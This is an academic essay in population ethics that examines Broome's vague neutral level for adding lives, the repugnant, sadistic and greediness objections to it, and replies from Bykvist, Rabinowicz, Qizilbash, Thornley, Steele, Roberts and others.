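Broome also has to set the single neutral level at a particular value. Suppose zero wellbeing represents a life that is neutral for the person living it, meaning that at every moment continuing to live is exactly as good for her as dying. If the neutral level for adding people is also zero, Broome's theory implies what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, 1,001 people at 1 would be better than ten people at 100, because their total wellbeing is 1,001 rather than 1,000.

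Raising the neutral level to 2 reverses that verdict, because each life at 1 now makes the world worse. But it leads to the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people whose lives are bad can be better than adding people whose lives are good. In Vallentyne's example, adding two people at −1 has a value of −6, since each is 3 below the neutral level, and adding seven people at 1 has a value of −7. Adding the two bad lives is therefore better, even though the seven lives are worth living. With a higher neutral level, adding even better lives can be worse than adding miserable ones.

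Broome responds that a suitably vague level largely avoids both conclusions. If the candidate levels run from 0 to 3, the seven lives at 1 are better than the two at −1 when the level is below 1.8, and worse when it is above, so the theory no longer implies that the bad lives are definitely better. Gustaf Arrhenius, in another chapter of the Andersson and Herlitz collection, objects that this isn't enough. However many people suffer, and however badly, there is some number of lives worth living that would not be definitely better to add than the lives of suffering. Most of us are confident that adding the good lives would be better.

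The vague band therefore causes problems at any width. A narrow band leaves the theory close to one of the two conclusions, while a wide band makes more comparisons indeterminate. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, points out that Broome admits a wide band has "incredible" implications.

Bykvist would put the neutral level at zero and accept the repugnant conclusion. He notes that Broome himself gives reasons to distrust our aversion to that conclusion. Broome thinks the aversion depends on the intuition of neutrality, and that we have a poor grasp of very large numbers. Bykvist also rejects Broome's two arguments for a positive level.

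Broome first argues that a life at zero may be as bad as a whole life in a coma, and that it would surely be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that the life cannot be bad for the person, or it would not be at zero. If it is bad because it is meaningless, the badness must come from something other than her wellbeing, but in Broome's framework the value of the world depends only on people's wellbeing and how it is distributed. A life with zero wellbeing at every moment could also be full of worthwhile struggle, with pleasures and pains that exactly balance.

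The other argument for a positive neutral level is that it explains why we value long lives. One life containing 4 units of wellbeing has a value of 4 − *ν*, while two shorter lives with 2 units each have a total value of 4 − 2*ν*, so the single long life is better if *ν* is positive. Broome's example is a couple who can either extend their child's life or have a new baby. Bykvist thinks we favour the existing child because she would otherwise lose something, and because parents have special duties to their children. The formula reflects neither reason, since it would favour one long life over two short ones even if none of the people existed yet. It also would not protect the existing child from being replaced by a baby with a blissful life unless the neutral level were extremely high, and a level that high would make the sadistic conclusion much worse.

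Roger Crisp, in *Neutrality and Pleasure* (2007), also recommends that Broome make his task easier, in his case by denying neutrality and accepting hedonism, the view that only good experiences are good and only bad ones are bad. If hedonism is true of the world as a whole, a blank life is at the neutral level. Broome doubts this because it implies that adding someone whose only experience was one brief good one would make the world better. His reply has some force against hedonism, but Bykvist's proposal does not depend on hedonism. Bykvist also allows that the level at which a life is neutral for the person may be vague.

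### What the couple may do

If Broome is right, a couple who decide not to have a child will often leave the world worse than they could have made it. But it does not follow that they do wrong. In 2005 Broome suggested that part of the intuition of neutrality may concern our moral responsibilities rather than goodness. Perhaps the couple have no responsibility to make the world better by having a child. Perhaps we also have no responsibility for the size of the population, and may ignore the good or bad that global warming does by changing it.

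Vallentyne defends a stronger version of this thought. He holds that an act is permissible if it wrongs nobody, and that we never wrong a person by failing to create her. On this view, the couple may remain childless however good their child's life would have been. It would also be permissible to create someone with a life at 1, if that is the best life she could have and nobody else could be better off. If the neutral level might be 2, Broome's theory makes it at least indeterminate whether creating her makes the world worse. Vallentyne objects that creating her would then be "vaguely wrong", but he moves from "worse" to "wrong" by assuming that we must always do what is best.

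Broome does not make that assumption, and the couple's freedom depends on rejecting it. He offers his own suggestion only as a possibility and does not work out when we may disregard the goodness of adding people.

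## Can a neutral range be defended against the greediness objection?

Broome expects a neutral addition to leave other gains and losses counting as before. In 2009 Rabinowicz argued that a defender of the intuition need not accept this. He treats adding Cain at level 3 as an operation that turns any distribution without Cain into one that includes him at 3 and is otherwise the same. This operation is *neutral* if the result is never better or worse than the original distribution. It is *strongly neutral* if it also preserves every comparison with other distributions. For example, a distribution that was worse than A before Cain was added must still be worse than A afterwards.

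In Broome's example of four distributions, D is worse than A because Eve has less. C is D with Cain added at 3. If adding him were strongly neutral, C would also be worse than A. But C is incommensurate with A, so adding him is neutral, though not strongly neutral. Rabinowicz concludes that the greediness objection refutes only strong neutrality, which he also rejects.

His definition implies that a strongly neutral change must leave the world exactly as good as it was, because every distribution is exactly as good as itself. Broome proved that this can happen at one level of wellbeing at most. Anyone who has moved from equal goodness to incommensurateness has therefore already given up strong neutrality, and greediness is not a new contradiction in their remaining view.

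The weaker claim that remains is less useful, though. It applies to the couple whose child would affect nobody else, but not to road safety, where other people gain as well. Rabinowicz replies that the intuition, as *Weighing Lives* first defined it, was only that an addition has no positive or negative value "in itself". He is right about the definition, but nearly every real decision that changes the population also helps or harms somebody, so the weaker claim will seldom settle one.

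### Why would the two worlds be incommensurate?

Incommensurateness "looks like a fudge" without an explanation, and Broome's demand for one still needs an answer. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash recounts the example Broome used in 2007 to illustrate this demand. If we value two glasses of lemonade only for the pleasure they give, and neither is better, we naturally take them to be equally good.

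Rabinowicz answers by appealing to *parity*, a relation Ruth Chang proposed for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. He defines value relations by the preferences we ought to have. One thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we are required to be indifferent. They are on a par if we may prefer either one to the other.

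Each level in the neutral range then gives one permissible way to rank worlds. Someone who subtracts 2.5 from each person's wellbeing prefers A to C, and someone who subtracts 1.5 prefers C to A. Both preferences are permissible, so A and C are on a par, although no values conflict. Rabinowicz also allows more cautious preferences, where someone prefers one world to another only if it ranks higher at every level in some part of the range.

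Broome replied in 2009 that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste, but that this is implausible for preferences about the moral value of the world. Qizilbash suggests in Rabinowicz's defence that public morality may not require any particular preference about mere additions. Rabinowicz finds it dogmatic to insist on a single permissible ranking. People differ on how good a person's life would have to be for them to want to add her, and he sees no reason why all but one of them must be mistaken.

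That is a reasonable defence of the possibility of parity, but it doesn't fully meet the demand for an explanation. Rabinowicz takes the neutral range as given and uses it to define which preferences are permissible, so those preferences cannot explain why there is a range. As Qizilbash notes, one can still ask why either preference is permissible in cases of mere addition.

### Parity as rough equality

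Qizilbash had already defended the neutral range with a different conception of parity. Suppose an excellent French meal is neither better nor worse than an excellent Italian one. As with the choices facing Sartre's student, a slight improvement to one need not make it better than the other. But Qizilbash thinks such meals are roughly equal, so any significant improvement to one would make it better.

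On this view, the neutral range contains lives that are merely satisfactory, and having a child who would live such a life is morally indifferent, much as the intuition suggests. Adding a flourishing life makes the world better, and adding a miserable one makes it worse.

Rough equality might also limit greediness. In 2007 Qizilbash offered a "hunch" that if adding people is on a par with not adding them, adding them cannot justify any significant sacrifice of other values. It might still cancel insignificant losses, but that kind of greediness is not obviously implausible. Broome replied the same year that the losses in his examples are significant, since they include the harm done by global warming.

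Qizilbash cannot simply add the hunch to the rest of the theory. Suppose a hundred people join Adam and Eve at 1, a neutral level, and suppose that raising all the newcomers to 3 would be an improvement even if it caused Eve a significant loss. According to the hunch, the original world is better than this final world. The final world is better than the one in which the newcomers live at 1, so the original world must also be better than the one in which they live at 1. This contradicts the neutrality of adding people at 1. Qizilbash would have to deny that many small gains to the newcomers can outweigh one significant loss to Eve. Many people do deny this, but the denial is a substantial claim about how to weigh people's interests, and it does not follow from parity.

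Broome's second objection is that the range must be narrow if every significant improvement to an added life takes that life out of the range. Most people think the range is wide. In his later paper, Qizilbash offers several ways to widen it. A great variety of lives may count as merely satisfactory in the ordinary sense. Or adding a single person may make the world better only if their life is more than flourishing, perhaps superlative. One could also drop the idea that any significant change tips the balance, which allows a range with no upper limit. But the wider the range, the less parity resembles rough equality, and the weaker the original reason for expecting parity to cancel only small losses.

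The later paper also answers the complaint about lemonade. Parfit compared poets with a novelist and found their achievements only roughly comparable, even though achievement is a single value. Different people may realise one value in different ways, and adding a person introduces a dimension that is missing when we compare worlds with the same population. Qizilbash concedes that it would be ad hoc to find parity only in mere addition, but says the view need not be restricted in that way.

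In response to the greediness objection, Qizilbash now doubts that the view should extend beyond mere addition. In 2012 Broome restated the intuition to include cases in which existing people gain or lose. On this version, if the added people are in the neutral range, whichever world is better for the existing people is better overall. Qizilbash replies that this goes beyond the "core" intuition, which requires only that a neutral range exist. His reply is consistent, but he thereby gives up trying to show that greediness is mild.

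### Reasons that depend on existence

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) calls Broome's stronger requirement the non-greediness principle. Frick rejects the principle. Qizilbash cites his paper and Rabinowicz's as showing that it goes beyond the core intuition. Thornley lists Frick among the philosophers willing to accept greedy neutrality.

Frick also has a possible explanation of why adding people is neutral. He thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. If Cain is going to exist, we have a reason to give him a wellbeing of 3 instead of 1. But the wellbeing he would have is not a reason to create him. Broome considered a similar idea, conditional good, in 1994 and judged it incoherent, but he was objecting to a version on which A was exactly as good as both B and B+, not incommensurate with them.

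Conditional reasons explain neutrality better than they explain greediness. When we compare A with C, Eve's loss is a reason against C, and Cain's wellbeing is supposed to give us no reason to bring him into existence, so it seems that C should be worse. C avoids being worse than A only because it is better than B, which is not worse than A. A defender can accept this result to keep the ordering transitive, but it doesn't follow from the idea that made conditional reasons appealing.

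### Lives that are neutral for the people who live them

In his 2009 paper, Rabinowicz also suggested an explanation for the neutral range. Some lives may be neither better nor worse for the person living them than never existing. The neutral range could then consist of exactly those lives, so that adding a person makes the world better only if existence is better for her.

Broome avoids comparisons between a life and nonexistence, which seem to imply that someone who never existed would have been worse off. Rabinowicz thinks we can make these comparisons without that absurdity. On his view, one thing can be better for a person than another only if she exists. So existing can be better for her than not existing, even though nothing would have been worse for her if she had never existed. He analyses existing as better for her if we ought to prefer it for her sake.

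Under this proposal, adding a life above the range always makes the world better and adding one below the range always makes it worse, so adding bad lives can never be better than adding good ones. The repugnant conclusion also becomes easier to accept. A range of neutral lives separates the worst good life from the best bad one, so even the worst good life is considerably better than a life worth not living.

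The proposal has its own problem with lives inside the range. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 3, and compare adding two people at −10 with adding twenty-seven people at 2. At *v* = 1, the two wretched lives have a total value of −22 and the twenty-seven neutral lives a total of 27. At *v* = 3, the totals are −26 and −27. The two additions are therefore incommensurate, so it isn't better to add the neutral lives than the wretched ones. Rabinowicz notes that this happens however bad the bad lives are, provided there are enough neutral ones.

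Rabinowicz returned to the proposal in *Getting Personal*, a 2022 handbook chapter, and found that it has "worrisome implications" for neutral-range utilitarianism. One difficulty concerns comparisons between lives. If one life is exactly as good for a person as nonexistence, and another is incommensurate with nonexistence, the two lives must be incommensurate with each other. Neutral-range utilitarianism rules this out because it gives every life a single number. Rabinowicz now thinks that wellbeing has several dimensions, and that different permissible ways of weighting them can leave two lives incommensurate. According to Thornley, Broome responded in *Loosening the Betterness Ordering of Lives* that it is obviously indeterminate how some pairs of lives compare, but did not explain why. Rabinowicz and Broome therefore agree that no precise ranking covers every pair of lives, but disagree,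 as they do about populations, over whether the gaps are incommensurateness or vagueness.

Making the range personal does not reduce its greediness and arguably makes the greediness harder to accept. If Cain lives at a level within the range, existence is not better for him than nonexistence, yet adding him can still cancel Eve's loss.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Maximal greediness arises wherever the neutral range lies. Thornley traces it to the assumption that every life has a place on a single scale. The problem also arises in reverse if the range includes lives that contain a little suffering and nothing good, since adding enough of them to a terrible population makes it no longer worse than a wonderful one.

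Thornley also objects that the theory makes any two populations of the same size comparable, including populations of one person. But a turbulent life of "soaring highs and crushing lows" might be incommensurate with a drab life of background music and potatoes, since slightly improving the drab life by adding ketchup need not make it the better of the two.

Thornley's alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, locates the imprecision inside each life. In its simplest form, a life contains an amount of happiness *h* and an amount of suffering *s*, and no exact rate of exchange between them is correct. Its value at a weight *r* is

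*r* × *h* − (1 − *r*) × *s*

Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. One population is at least as good as another if its total value is at least as great at every admissible weight. A life with 4 units of happiness and 4 of suffering has a value of −0.8 at the lowest weight and +0.8 at the highest, so adding it makes the world neither better nor worse. A blank life has a value of zero at every weight, so adding one leaves the world exactly as good. Adding a life with some happiness and no suffering always makes the world better.

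Thornley's view therefore avoids maximal greediness. Blank lives cancel nothing, only lives that contain something good can cancel a loss, and only lives that contain something bad can cancel a gain. But much ordinary greediness remains. Suppose we add a hundred lives, each with 4 units of good and 4 of bad, while existing people lose 100 units of happiness between them. At a weight of 0.6 the value of the world rises by 20, and at 0.4 it falls by 120, so the two changes together do not make the world worse. Adding more such lives would cancel a larger loss, and Thornley's view sets no limit on how much they can cancel together.

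Thornley also accepts a version of the repugnant conclusion. Because any life with a little happiness and no suffering is good to add, a large enough population of such lives is better than any given population of wonderful ones.

### Gains that stop counting

Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, approaches greediness through *longtermism*, the view that moral assessment must consider even very distant consequences. Many longtermists give great weight to preventing extinction because so many good lives could follow. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objected that if adding people is neutral, those extra lives do not by themselves make the world better, and the longtermists' calculation is mistaken. Steele replies that greedy neutrality supports the critics' case less than they expect.

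Steele gives a general recipe for producing greediness. It starts with any population and adds people at the edge of the neutral range. It then replaces the enlarged population with a better distribution that has the same number of people but leaves the original people worse off. This last distribution will not be worse than the starting point. How greedy neutrality is therefore depends on which distributions count as better when the number of people is the same. Steele thinks Broome's argument about global warming assumes a thoroughly person-affecting version of neutrality, and that comparing equally large populations by total wellbeing would make neutrality less greedy.

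A less greedy neutral range is still very greedy. If outcomes are compared by totals, as in critical-range utilitarianism, enough extra lives can offset any loss or gain to present people, even if the extra lives are excellent. Steele suggests that offsetting gains is more disturbing than offsetting losses.

Setiya discusses three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. He wanted to avoid the longtermist verdict that the gap between the last two is larger than the gap between the first two. Neutrality does avoid it, since the last two are plausibly incommensurate, but then world peace and extinction are plausibly incommensurate too. If so, moving from extinction to world peace does not make the world better, even though the people already alive gain enormously and the people added have excellent lives. When an addition cancels a loss, the added people's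 good lives can at least be weighed against the harm, but in this case no one is harmed.

The problem is worst if the range has no upper limit, as Narveson's slogan suggests. Suppose Adam and Eve each gain 1,000 and Cain is born at 100. At *v* = 0 the value of the world rises by 2,100, but at *v* = 3,000 it falls by 900, so the change is not an improvement. In critical-range utilitarianism without an upper limit, adding one person cancels any finite gain.

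This result also depends on how we compare populations of the same size. Judged by totals, the outcome just described is worse than one in which Adam and Eve gain nothing and Cain lives at 3,000. That second outcome is a mere addition, so it is not better than the starting point. Someone who denies that Cain's extra 2,900 would outweigh the loss of 1,000 each to Adam and Eve can reject the argument. But this defence needs a theory of same-sized populations that rejects every such trade, and in each of these trades somebody who will exist anyway forgoes a large benefit.

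Steele allows that some version of neutrality may still be defensible. In the talk's abstract, Steele stresses that we must in any case consider future people when deciding how to treat present ones, and recommends that critics of longtermism question its empirical assumptions instead.

### A narrower claim

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) keeps neutrality from being greedy by treating the addition of a person as neutral only if no available outcome would be better for her. Roberts takes "neutral" to mean exactly as good, and regards Broome's argument as showing that some such restriction is essential. If A, B and B+ are all available, B+ is exactly as good as A, but B is worse than both because Cain would have been better off in B+. B and B+ are never both as good as A in the same choice, so the original contradiction does not arise.

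On Roberts's view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if she exists in it. Cain's lower wellbeing therefore counts against B, but his absence from A does not count against A. Roberts also denies that creating twenty more children could make up for letting a two-year-old's wellbeing fall from 10 to zero, so on this view adding people does not cancel losses to others.

The drawback of Roberts's restriction is that it makes the comparison between A and B depend on what else we could have done. B is exactly as good as A when B+ is unavailable but worse when B+ is available, even though nobody's life in either distribution has changed. Broome's betterness ordering compares distributions by who exists in them and how well their lives go, and Roberts's restriction does not fit into an ordering of that kind.
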